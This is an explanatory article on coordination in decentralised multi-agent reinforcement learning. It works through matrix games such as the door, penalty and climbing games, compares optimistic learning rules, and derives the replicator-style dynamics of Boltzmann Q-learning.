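# Coordination dynamics in decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning: when coordination emerges, fluctuates or breaks down

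## Independent learners, shared tasks and what counts as coordination

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward may depend on what all of them do. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, list robot arms, teams of robots that carry loads together and urban traffic control among its applications.

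In decentralised learning, no central program directs the learning. Each agent adjusts its behaviour based on its own rewards while the others do the same, so each learns in an environment that the others keep changing. The agents' actions may come to fit together, but the agents may also keep reacting to one another indefinitely or settle into joint behaviour that serves all of them badly. Settling down (convergence) is therefore different from fitting together (coordination), and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

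### Two robots and two doors

Suppose two robots, A and B, carry a table towards a wall with two doors. Each picks a door without knowing the other's pick. If they pick the same door, the table goes through and both receive a reward of 10. If they pick different doors, the table jams and both receive 0.

| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | 10 | 0 |
| **A goes right** | 0 | 10 |

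Claus and Boutilier (1998) used this pattern of rewards in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, one of the first careful studies of the subject, and it is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a reward for each agent under every combination of actions. A combination such as (left, right) is a joint action. An agent's policy is the probabilities with which it picks its actions, and the joint policy is all the agents' policies at one moment.

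A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected reward, given what the others do. If B goes left with probability 0.8, A can expect 8 from going left and 2 from going right, so A's best response is to always go left. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The door game has three Nash equilibria: both robots always go left, both always go right, or both choose by tossing a fair coin. With the coin tosses, each robot can expect 5 from either door, so neither can do better by changing its policy alone, although together they get only half the reward they could.

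The door game is a coordination game because it has several equilibria and the agents do well only if their choices match. The rewards do not favour either door, so two robots that choose at random or from individual habit may well collide. The equilibria can also differ in value. If the right-hand door is narrowed so that a match there gives a reward of only 4, (right, right) is still an equilibrium because a robot that deviates alone gets 0, but it is worse than (left, left).

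It is also a potential game, which means that whenever one agent alone changes its action, a common function, the potential, changes by the same amount as that agent's reward. When all agents receive the same reward, that reward is itself a potential, but potential games can also have unequal rewards. Suppose B receives a bonus of 3 whenever A goes left. The two robots' rewards are no longer always equal, but B cannot influence the bonus, so its gain from switching doors is unchanged and the table above still serves as the potential. If agents in a potential game change their actions one at a time, and only when they gain by it, the potential rises with every change, so they cannot return to an earlier combination of actions. Agents that change at the same moment may cycle.

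Most tasks involve more than one choice. A Markov game therefore adds states. In state $s$, all agents act, each receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, which depends on the joint action. *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (Gronauer and Diepold, 2021) defines the game by its agents, the states, each agent's actions, this transition function, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. A policy now assigns action probabilities in every state. For the robots, suppose the state is the table's position and a matched choice gets the table through with probability 0.9; otherwise it stays in the room and they try again. The one-shot table of rewards is the special case with a single state. In many real tasks, the agents see only part of the state, and each must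 act on the history of its own observations.

### The learning rule

Q-learning is the standard example of a single-agent algorithm. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state: the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In independent Q-learning every agent $i$ runs this algorithm on its own actions and rewards. After taking action $a_i$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r_i$ and arriving in state $s'$, it makes the update

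$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\left[\,r_i + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i') - Q_i(s,a_i)\,\right].$$

The bracketed term is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the current estimate and the target built from the latest experience. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap one update closes. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The one-shot door game has no next state, so the rule simplifies to $Q_i(a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(a_i) + \alpha\,[r_i - Q_i(a_i)]$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a reward of 10 raises an estimate of 5 to 5.5.

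A is an independent learner because its update does not use B's action. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. Claus and Boutilier contrast it with a joint-action learner, which observes the other agents' actions and keeps a value for each joint action. That means four values in the door game instead of two.

The estimates do not yet determine behaviour, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never find out that another has become better. Under the epsilon-greedy rule the agent takes its best-looking action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks at random. Boltzmann choice grades the randomness by the estimates:

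$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_i(s,a_i)/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q_i(s,b)/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the exploration rate, which many authors call temperature. If an agent's estimates are 8 for left and 2 for right, it goes left more than 99% of the time at $T=1$, about 88% at $T=3$, and only 55% at $T=30$. These probabilities depend on the size of $T$ relative to the differences in reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $T$ by ten. As long as $T$ stays above zero, every action keeps some probability, and the natural resting points are quantal response equilibria. In these equilibria, each agent plays the actions that are better given what the others do more often, and $T$ sets how random its choices are.

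### Training with and without a centre

Decentralised training means that no component sees all agents' actions or combines their updates. The main alternative is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the training algorithm may use every agent's observations, actions and policies, but each agent acts only on its own observations once training is over. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as the most common arrangement. Some practical shortcuts fall between the two, such as a neural network or a store of past experience that all agents share. Agents trained this way may act separately, but their training is not strictly decentralised.

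Central information helps agents learn. Gronauer and Diepold report several comparisons in which separately trained agents learned more slowly or ended up with worse policies than centrally trained ones. Designers often do without central information because they have no choice. As Amato notes, centralised training needs a separate training phase, for instance in a simulator, and agents that must learn while deployed do not have one. These agents may also lack a channel for sharing their observations. Matignon and colleagues, who write with robots in mind, consider it hard for one robot to observe what all the others are doing.

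Scale is another reason to use independent learners, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Seven agents with six actions each have $6^7 = 279{,}936$ joint actions. A joint-action learner needs a value for each of these in every state, whereas seven independent learners need a total of 42 values per state. Privacy can also matter when the agents belong to different owners. An independent learner can train without disclosing its rewards or data, though its behaviour may still reveal some of this information.

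### A partner that keeps changing

A's estimates in the door game depend on B's behaviour, even though A's update doesn't take B into account. If B goes left with probability $q$, going left is worth $10q$ to A and going right is worth $10(1-q)$. If B chooses at random ($q=0.5$), both are worth 5. If B moves to $q=0.8$, the values become 8 and 2. If B then drifts to $q=0.3$, perhaps because of its own unlucky experiences, they become 3 and 7. The action "go left" hasn't changed, but its value to A has gone from 5 to 8 to 3, and A's best response has switched from left to right.

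The estimates follow these changes late and unevenly. Suppose A has learned the values 8 for going left and 2 for going right when B moves to $q = 0.3$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, A's estimate for going left falls on average from 8 to 7.5, then to 7.05, and so on towards 3. But its estimate for going right stays at 2 until A tries going right, even though going right is now worth 7. If A never explores, it will keep going left unless a run of low rewards pushes its estimate for going left below 2.

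This is non-stationarity: the rewards and transitions that one agent faces change over time because the other agents are learning. In a game with several states the transitions move too. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probabilities of the next state, as agent $i$ experiences them at time $t$, as

$$P_i^t(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid s),$$

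where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$. This is the effective transition kernel. To compute it, take every combination of actions the others might choose, weight the resulting transition by the probability of that combination under their current policies, and add up. In the version of the door game where a matched choice succeeds with probability 0.9, A's chance of getting the table through on the left is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ when B goes left 80% of the time, and $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ when B does so 30% of the time. The building and the table have not changed. Yamaguchi's term for the change of this kernel over training is kernel drift.

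The formula holds only if agents see the full state and choose independently of one another given that state. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) adds that the other agents' policies must stay fixed within an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). If B remembers which door it tried last, the table's position is no longer enough to predict what B will do, and B's memory has to become part of the state. Rewards can also change while the transition kernel stays the same. The one-shot door game has no transitions, so all of its non-stationarity is in the rewards.

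For a single agent, Q-learning comes with a strong guarantee. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1, provided that rewards are bounded, the agent stores its estimates in a table, it tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each state and action satisfy

$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k^2 < \infty.$$

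The infinite sum lets the estimates move far enough to correct any initial error. The finite sum of squares makes the updates shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. These conditions rest on the assumption that expected rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and the agent's own action.

Their proof relies on an assumption that a learning partner violates. Watkins and Dayan imagine each step of experience written on a card, and build an artificial decision process from the growing deck. The rewards and transitions of this artificial process approach those of the real one because the cards are unbiased samples of the real process. If B's policy changes during training, the early cards are samples of a different process. The learning rate $\alpha_k = 1/k$ satisfies both conditions and makes A's estimate a plain average of all rewards so far. If the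 true value is 8 for the first 100 tries and 3 for the next 100, A's estimate ends near 5.5, which was never correct. A constant learning rate reduces the weight of old experience faster, but it violates the second condition, and the estimate keeps fluctuating even when B's policy is fixed.

A loses the guarantee of convergence but may still converge. If B's policy settles, A's problem becomes stationary and the theorem applies again from that point, so long as A keeps exploring. But B's policy settles only if A's does, and the single-agent theorem doesn't cover two agents learning together. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that independent learners may fail to converge outside several special settings, yet often perform satisfactorily in practice. Amato, in a version dated September 2026, still considers it an open question which assumptions make independent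 Q-learning converge, and what it converges to.

*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) offers one explanation for the practical success: when all agents share one reward, that reward consistently favours jointly good actions. This claim is probably too strong. A shared reward removes conflict between the robots, but in the door game, where going left is jointly good, A will usually get a low reward for going left while B mostly goes right.

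### Three tests

Claus and Boutilier opened their study by asking whether learning algorithms converge when several agents learn at once, whether they reach equilibria, and whether those equilibria are optimal. These are three separate tests. The door game with the narrow right-hand door, where matching gives a reward of 10 on the left and 4 on the right, shows how learners can pass one test and fail another.

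The convergence test is whether the joint policy stops changing. If the robots start at different doors and each keeps switching to the door the other has just used, they switch at the same moment and miss each other every time, so the joint policy never converges. Convergence here refers to behaviour, so value estimates can still shift slightly after the choices have stopped changing.

The equilibrium test is whether the joint policy at which learning stops is a Nash equilibrium, or a quantal response equilibrium if exploration continues. Learning can also stop at a joint policy that is neither. Suppose both robots start with all estimates at 0, never explore, and break ties by repeating their last action. If A begins on the left and B on the right, both receive 0, no estimate changes, and they jam the table every time. This behaviour is stable, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because either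 robot could gain by changing doors while the other did not.

The quality test compares the outcome with what the agents could have achieved. Two robots that always meet at the narrow door have converged to an equilibrium, but they earn 4 when they could have earned 10. When agents have different rewards, the usual minimum standard for a good outcome is Pareto-optimality, which means that no other joint policy gives some agent more without giving another less. Matignon and colleagues point out that in games with one shared reward, every Pareto-optimal joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium. The reverse does not hold, since meeting at the narrow door is an equilibrium but is not Pareto-optimal.

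A high score does not prove convergence either. If the two doors are equally wide, robots that both go left on odd days and right on even days collect 10 every time, but their joint policy never settles.

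## How independent learners settle on a joint action, and why it is often the wrong one

Claus and Boutilier point out that if both robots in the door game (10 for a match, 0 for a jam) keep choosing at random, each robot's estimates for left and right both approach 5. Chance leaves each robot with one estimate slightly above the other, but A may end up favouring left and B right. Their preferences begin to line up only when the robots act on their estimates while they are still learning, because one robot's preference then affects the rewards the other receives for left and right.

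Boltzmann choice has this effect, and at a low enough exploration rate it amplifies small preferences. Suppose a few lucky matches lead A to go left with probability 0.55. Left is now worth 5.5 to B and right 4.5. At $T=2$, once B's estimates reflect these values, B goes left 62% of the time. That makes left worth 6.2 to A and right 3.8, so A starts going left 77% of the time, and B then does so 94% of the time. If the robots start with opposite preferences, they usually settle on the action favoured by the stronger one.

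Claus and Boutilier ran this game 100 times with an exploration rate that fell over time. The independent learners coordinated quickly and settled on each of the two equilibria in about half the trials. Their estimates tended to 10 for the action they settled on and to 0 for the other. Joint-action learners, which in this study also track how often the partner has used each door, did only somewhat better. Their extra knowledge has little effect on which door they choose, because a joint-action learner values each of its own doors by weighting the pair values by its beliefs about the partner and adding them up. The two totals are close to the estimates that an independent learner already holds.

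### Averaging over an exploring partner

Neither door is riskier than the other. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game adds risk, in the form of a penalty $k$ of zero or less. The stored text of their paper has damaged payoff tables, but Matignon and colleagues reprint the game:

| | B plays a | B plays b | B plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **A plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A plays c** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

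The pairs (a, a), (b, b) and (c, c) are all equilibria, but (b, b) pays only a fifth as much as the others. Early in training B explores, and to a first approximation it picks each action a third of the time. A's average rewards are then

$$\frac{10+k}{3}\ \text{ for a or c}, \qquad \frac{2}{3}\ \text{ for b}.$$

The risky actions look worse than the safe one, b, when $k$ is below $-8$. At $k=-100$ they average $-30$. B faces the same averages, so both agents drift towards b. Once B mostly plays b, A's three actions are worth about 0, 2 and 0, so b is A's best response. Exploration made both agents undervalue the risky actions, and this led them to an equilibrium in which both play b.

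Outcomes change gradually around the threshold of $-8$, because an agent's first few rewards can be far from the average. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials per penalty setting and found that good outcomes became less likely as the penalty grew. They plotted joint-action learners and report the same general pattern for independent ones. A large penalty also discourages the best actions long after exploration has stopped being uniform. At $k=-100$, if A's partner plays a 90% of the time and c the other 10%, A's action a is worth $9-10=-1$ on average, less than the 0 that A would get from b.

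This failure is known as relative overgeneralisation (Wei and Luke, 2016, *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*). Learners prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions earn higher rewards when paired with arbitrary actions of the partner. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the resulting joint policy as robust but sub-optimal. Relative overgeneralisation can occur without penalties. In Wei and Luke's example, the reward is 10 for (a, a), 0 for any other pair containing an a, 5 for (b, b), 6 for (b, c) and (c, b), and 7 for (c, c). Against a uniformly random partner, a, b and c average 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3, so the action needed for the best pair has the lowest average. In a worked example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two independent Q-learners get 4 instead of 10 for the same reason, in a game that a central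 planner would solve trivially.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game shows learners passing through several joint actions before they stop.

| | B plays a | B plays b | B plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **A plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two equilibria in which each agent sticks to one action, (a, a) and (b, b). If B chooses at random, A's average rewards for a, b and c are $-6.33$, $-5.67$ and $1.67$, as Matignon and colleagues calculate. The same calculation for B gives $-6.33$, $-7.67$ and $3.67$. Both agents therefore start by settling on c, and the reward for (c, c) is 5.

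This pair is not an equilibrium. While B keeps playing c, A would get 6 from b, and as long as A explores it eventually finds this out. The agents move to (b, c). Now B would get 7 from b instead of 6 from c, and B follows. At (b, b) the climb ends, because an agent that tries a alone gets $-30$. Only a joint move would take them from 7 to 11, and neither can make it alone. (Claus and Boutilier label the agents the other way round, so in their account B moves first.)

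Each of these steps happens only once the other agent's exploration has fallen far enough. Suppose B plays c except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, which it splits evenly between a and b. Then A's expected payoff is $6-17.5\varepsilon$ from b and $5-5\varepsilon$ from c, so b looks better only when $\varepsilon$ is below 8%. The same calculation for B's step gives a limit of about 5.4% on A's exploration. Above these limits, the occasional $-30$ outweighs the gain from switching.

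### What the convergence theorem promises

From such cases Claus and Boutilier drew a general theorem for repeated games with one shared reward. It has four conditions:

1. The learning rates shrink in the way that single-agent Q-learning requires.
2. Each agent samples each of its actions infinitely often.
3. Each agent's probability of choosing any given action is never zero.
4. The probability that an agent takes an action other than its current best estimate goes to zero.

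The third condition rules out deterministic exploration schedules, under which the agents might always explore in step with each other. The fourth makes the agents use what they have learned. Let $E_t$ be the probability that the agents play a deterministic equilibrium in round $t$. The theorem states that for any $\delta,\varepsilon>0$ there is a time after which

$$\Pr\big(|E_t-1|<\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta .$$

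It covers independent learners and joint-action learners alike.

The supporting argument is informal. Agents that have reached an equilibrium can leave it only through many exploratory moves in quick succession, which become less likely as exploration declines. If the agents are not at an equilibrium, at least one of them could do better by switching actions. That agent keeps sampling the better action, and eventually samples it often enough while its partner's action stays the same to learn that it is better. Each switch then raises the shared reward, as it did from 5 to 6 to 7. Because the shared reward is a potential function, these switches must end at an equilibrium.

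None of this favours the best equilibrium. The theorem guarantees the first two of the three tests, convergence and equilibrium, but not the third, quality. Claus and Boutilier also doubted its practical value in complicated games. The decay in exploration that makes the agents settle also slows each switch, and by then the learning rate has fallen too, so old estimates take longer to correct. A joint-action learner is also delayed because it must see its partner's new action many times before these observations outweigh a long record of the old one.

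Claus and Boutilier found a partial remedy for joint-action learners. An agent that knows the value of every pair of actions can favour those with a high best-case reward, discounted by how likely its partner is to choose the matching action. In the penalty game with a moderate penalty, agents using this rule reached a best equilibrium every time. Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done for independent learners, which cannot tell which partner action produced a bad reward.

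### Five obstacles

Matignon and colleagues later sorted the difficulties that cooperative independent learners face into five types, which helps explain why a remedy works in one game and fails in another.

Pareto-selection is the problem of choosing between several best equilibria when combining actions from different ones gives a lower reward. In the penalty game with $k=-100$, a and c each belong to a best pair of actions. If each agent picks either a or c, there are four possible combinations, and two of them give a reward of $-100$. If $k$ were 10, all four would give a reward of 10 and the problem would vanish, although the game would have more best equilibria.

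The same game also shows non-stationarity, because A's reward for action a drops from 10 to $-100$ when B switches from a to c.

A game can also have noise of its own, which Matignon and colleagues call stochasticity. In one variant of the climbing game, the pair (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a fixed 7. When A plays b and receives 0, it cannot tell whether B chose a different action or (b, b) happened to give 0.

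The fourth obstacle, alter-exploration, comes from the exploratory moves of the other agents. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability that at least one of them is exploring is

$$\psi = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the chance that at least one agent explores in a given round is 19% for two agents and 41% for five. An exploratory move does not mean that an agent has changed its policy. If the others adapt to it anyway, they disrupt what the explorer has learned, and the agents can lose a good joint policy. Wei and Luke show this in a fully noisy climbing game. After about 2,000 rounds, both agents correctly gave action a the highest estimate, but they kept exploring and had switched to (c, c) by about round 2,500.

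An equilibrium is shadowed by another joint policy if the worst payoff when one agent deviates from the equilibrium is lower than the worst payoff when one agent deviates from the other policy. In the climbing game, the worst payoff after a lone deviation is $-30$ from (a, a) or (b, b) but 0 from (c, c), so (c, c) shadows both equilibria. Shadowing is close to relative overgeneralisation, but it compares worst cases instead of averages. In Wei and Luke's example without penalties, the worst payoff after a lone deviation is 0 from both (a, a) and (c, c), so (c, c) does not shadow (a, a), yet learners that average their payoffs over a partner's random actions still prefer c.

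### Ignoring bad outcomes

If low rewards mostly reflect a partner's exploration, an agent might do better to disregard them. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method on this assumption. Their distributed Q-learning starts every estimate at the lowest possible reward and lets it move only upwards. In a game with one state the rule is

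$$Q_i(a_i)\leftarrow \max\{Q_i(a_i),\,r\},$$

and with several states $r+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(s',b)$ takes the place of $r$.

In the climbing game, A's estimates rise to 11, 7 and 5, the largest rewards in its three rows. B's rise to 11, 7 and 6. Both agents now rank a first, and (a, a) yields 11. The rule works in any deterministic game with a shared reward because each estimate is a reward that the agent's action actually yields with some partner action, and every agent's highest estimate is the same. If only one joint action yields that reward, each agent ranks its part of that joint action first.

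The agents also need a second rule, for breaking ties. In the penalty game, their estimates for a, b and c become 10, 2 and 10, so one agent may still pick a while the other picks c. Lauer and Riedmiller's agents therefore keep their current action until another has a strictly higher estimate. If the first reward of 10 arrives at (a, a), both agents receive it in the same round and commit to a. A later 10 at (c, c) only equals the estimate for a, so neither agent switches. The shared reward thus lets the agents coordinate although neither observes the other. With both rules, the method provably finds an optimal joint policy in deterministic cooperative Markov games.

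The argument fails when rewards are noisy. If (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, the largest reward seen for b is 14, above the 11 for a. Optimistic agents therefore settle on (b, b), although its average reward is 7, and later zeros can't correct them because the rule discards low rewards.

In 2007 Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, proposed a compromise with two learning rates. With $\delta=r-Q_i(a_i)$,

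$$Q_i(a_i)\leftarrow\begin{cases}Q_i(a_i)+\alpha\,\delta & \text{if }\delta\ge 0\\ Q_i(a_i)+\beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad 0<\beta<\alpha .$$

Setting $\beta=\alpha$ gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting $\beta=0$ gives a learner that never lowers its estimates. If the partner's action probabilities stay fixed, each estimate hovers where the upward and downward corrections balance. The matrix-game tests of hysteretic Q-learning used $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$. With these values and a uniformly random partner in the climbing game, A's estimates for actions a, b and c settle near 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, and B's settle near 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4. Action a has the highest estimate for both agents, even though its average payoff is far below that of c.

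The agents are still somewhat vulnerable to noise. If both regularly play b in the noisy version, the estimate for b stays near 12.7, because upward corrections count ten times as much as downward ones. That is more than the 11 that (a, a) pays.

Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. An agent ignores most low rewards at first, when its partners are still exploring, and gradually begins to count them. In Wei and Luke's version each action has its own leniency value $\tau_i(a_i)$, which starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% every time the agent picks that action. A reward at or above the current estimate always leads to an update. A lower one does so only with probability

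$$1-e^{-1/(\theta\,\tau_i(a_i))},$$

where $\theta$ sets how long the leniency lasts. With $\theta=1$, a new action's estimate responds to about 2% of low rewards. After the agent has picked the action 500 times the figure is about 22%, and after 1,000 times about 95%, by which point the learner is close to an averaging one. Since each action has its own value, a rarely tried action keeps its leniency while a familiar one loses it. Amato gives this as the reason that lenient learning can outperform the hysteretic rule, which treats all actions alike. Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, support the idea with equations for the learning dynamics, which they used to map the starting points that lead to optimal and suboptimal solutions in two coordination games.

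Optimism makes learners sensitive to their starting values. If an initial estimate is too high, a lenient learner at first discards the low rewards that would bring it down, whereas an averaging learner uses them to correct it. In the climbing game, Wei and Luke's agents succeeded much less often when their initial estimates were above about 10.

### How the rules compare

In 2012, Matignon and colleagues tested five methods on the penalty and climbing games: plain, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning, WoLF-PHC, and recursive FMQ. WoLF-PHC adjusts its policy slowly while it is doing better than its past average and quickly while it is doing worse. Recursive FMQ records how often an action yields its highest known reward, and moves its estimate closer to that reward the more often this happens. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials that ended at a best joint action. A dash marks a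 combination they did not test.

| | Penalty, $k=0$ | Penalty, $k=-100$ | Climbing | Climbing, one noisy pair | Climbing, all pairs noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 100 | 97 | 16 | – | – |
| Distributed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | – |
| WoLF-PHC | 100 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

Distributed learning's success rate falls from 100% to 7% when the reward for a single pair of actions becomes noisy. Recursive FMQ handles that pair because it weights the maximum reward by how often it occurs. When B plays b, A's action b earns 14 half the time and 7 on average, so recursive FMQ values b at 10.5, halfway between the two and just below the 11 for a.

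Plain Q-learning's 97% success rate with a penalty of $-100$ is surprising, because b clearly has the highest average reward against a random partner. The result depends on tuning. With the same starting exploration rate, the success rate ranged from 0% under a fast decay to 97% under a much slower one, and fell to 73% when the decay was slower still. The learning rate of 0.9 is probably another factor, because it makes each estimate mostly the last reward received rather than an average. In the 2007 experiments, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a faster decay, plain Q-learning reached a best pair in 64% of trials. Distributed learning without its tie rule reached one in 50.6% of trials in the same experiments, about what two agents would get by choosing independently between a and c.

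Most of the methods fail when these obstacles are combined. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to more agents and added noise. Plain Q-learning succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents but in only 10% with five. With five agents, hysteretic learning succeeded in 56% and recursive FMQ in 94%. But recursive FMQ works only in games with a single state. In a small game with several states, one of two agents first chooses between a safe branch and a risky one, where both agents must then choose matching actions. With a penalty of $-100$ for a mismatch and no noise, distributed and hysteretic learners took the best route in every trial and plain Q-learners in 6%. When the reward on the safe branch was noisy, the hysteretic learners dropped to 39% and the distributed ones to 0%.

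Disregarding penalties also leads agents to incur more of them, because an optimistic agent keeps no record of how heavily a failed attempt is penalised. In a pursuit task where two predators had to corner a prey together, distributed learners caught it more often than plain Q-learners did. But they incurred 6,109 penalties for collisions and unsupported attacks over the last 1,000 trials, compared with 2,325 for plain Q-learners.

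In Wei and Luke's larger comparison, with 10,000 runs per game, lenient learning had the most consistent results under noise. In the ordinary climbing game, the distributed, hysteretic and lenient rules succeeded in almost every run, and plain Q-learning in 17%. With one noisy pair, distributed learning succeeded in 28% of runs, hysteretic in 75% and lenient in 99%. With every pair noisy, the figures were 39%, 26% and 90%. Wei and Luke tuned every method separately for each game. For their own method, they set $\theta$ to ten million in the ordinary climbing game, a thousand with one noisy pair, and ten with every pair noisy. The noisier the rewards, the sooner the agents had to start taking low ones into account. An agent that does not know how noisy its environment is has no obvious way to choose $\theta$.

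Researchers have since applied these rules to agents that use neural networks. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* found lenient agents more likely than hysteretic ones to reach the optimal policy in object-transport tasks with noisy rewards. Researchers still use hysteretic learning as a baseline, for instance in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025). *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a hard test. Other independent learners do have proofs that they reach the best joint policy; they evaluate one policy for a long time before changing it.

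Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2023) report a less favourable result in *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models*. They gave the transport task four kinds of noisy reward, including rare but large rewards or losses, and compared neural-network learners with models that estimate an action's value from stored past outcomes, weighted by recency and frequency. The memory-based models learned faster and coordinated better. Two of the three also used the hysteretic or the lenient rule, so the advantage came from how they estimated value from noisy experience, not from giving up optimism.

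## Turning a learning algorithm into equations of motion

The success rates in the penalty and climbing games come from hundreds or thousands of simulated runs, and they change with the learning rate and the exploration schedule. Equations can help explain why. The usual method replaces each learner's random updates with their average and tracks how the joint policy changes. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2018) traces the method to Börgers and Sarin, who showed in 1997 that a very simple learning rule approaches an equation from evolutionary biology as its steps become small. Two groups independently derived the corresponding equation for Q-learning in 2003.

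### From estimates to probabilities

Take Boltzmann Q-learning in a game with a single state. Let $r_i(a)$ be the reward agent $i$ can expect from action $a$, given the other agents' current policies. The first step is to replace the random reward in the update by $r_i(a)$ and to treat the rounds as continuous time:

$$\frac{dQ_i(a)}{dt}=\alpha\,[\,r_i(a)-Q_i(a)\,].$$

The derivation already departs from the ordinary algorithm here, because this line applies to every action at every moment, while the algorithm updates only the estimate for the action the agent has just played.

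The second step differentiates the Boltzmann rule, which turns changes in the estimates into changes in the probabilities:

$$\frac{d\pi_i(a)}{dt}=\frac{\pi_i(a)}{T}\left[\frac{dQ_i(a)}{dt}-\sum_b\pi_i(b)\frac{dQ_i(b)}{dt}\right].$$

An action gains probability when its estimate rises faster than the average estimate.

The third step removes the estimates. The Boltzmann rule can be inverted to give $Q_i(a)=T\ln\pi_i(a)+C$, where $C$ is the same for all actions and therefore cancels when the average is subtracted. Putting the first line into the second gives

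$$\frac{d\pi_i(a)}{dt}=\underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{T}\,\pi_i(a)\Big[r_i(a)-\sum_b\pi_i(b)\,r_i(b)\Big]}_{\text{replicator term}}\;-\;\underbrace{\alpha\,\pi_i(a)\Big[\ln\pi_i(a)-\sum_b\pi_i(b)\ln\pi_i(b)\Big]}_{\text{exploration term}}.$$

The replicator term makes an action more likely when its reward is higher than the agent's current average. Biologists use the same expression for a species whose share of a population grows when it reproduces faster than average. The exploration term moves probability from common actions to rare ones, which pulls the policy towards uniform. This term comes from the $-Q_i(a)$ in the update, which discards a fraction $\alpha$ of the old estimate each time. If all actions earned the same reward, their estimates would become equal over time, and so would their probabilities.

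In the door game, suppose A goes left with probability 0.9, B goes left with probability 0.7, and $T=2$. Going left is worth 7 to A, going right is worth 3, and A's average is 6.6. The replicator term raises A's probability of going left at a rate of $0.180\alpha$, and the exploration term lowers it at a rate of $0.198\alpha$. The probability therefore falls slightly, even though left is the better door, towards the 0.88 that the Boltzmann rule assigns to these rewards.

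With the replicator term alone, the outcome depends heavily on the game. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) lists convergence in potential games, cycles in zero-sum games (where one agent's gain is another's loss) and chaos in several other classes of game.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call the full equation smooth Q-learning. They write $\beta_k$ for the coefficient $\alpha/T$, so their exploration rate, the ratio of the two coefficients, equals $T$. (Their appendix also uses $\beta_k$ for $1/T$, which loses a factor of $\alpha$ along the way. The form of the equation is unaffected.)

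### Where the motion stops

A policy that gives every action some probability stops changing when the two terms cancel for each action. That happens when $r_i(a)-T\ln\pi_i(a)$ has the same value for all of agent $i$'s actions, which means

$$\pi_i(a)=\frac{e^{r_i(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{r_i(b)/T}}.$$

If this holds for every agent at once, the joint policy is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent applies the Boltzmann rule to its true expected rewards given the other agents' policies.

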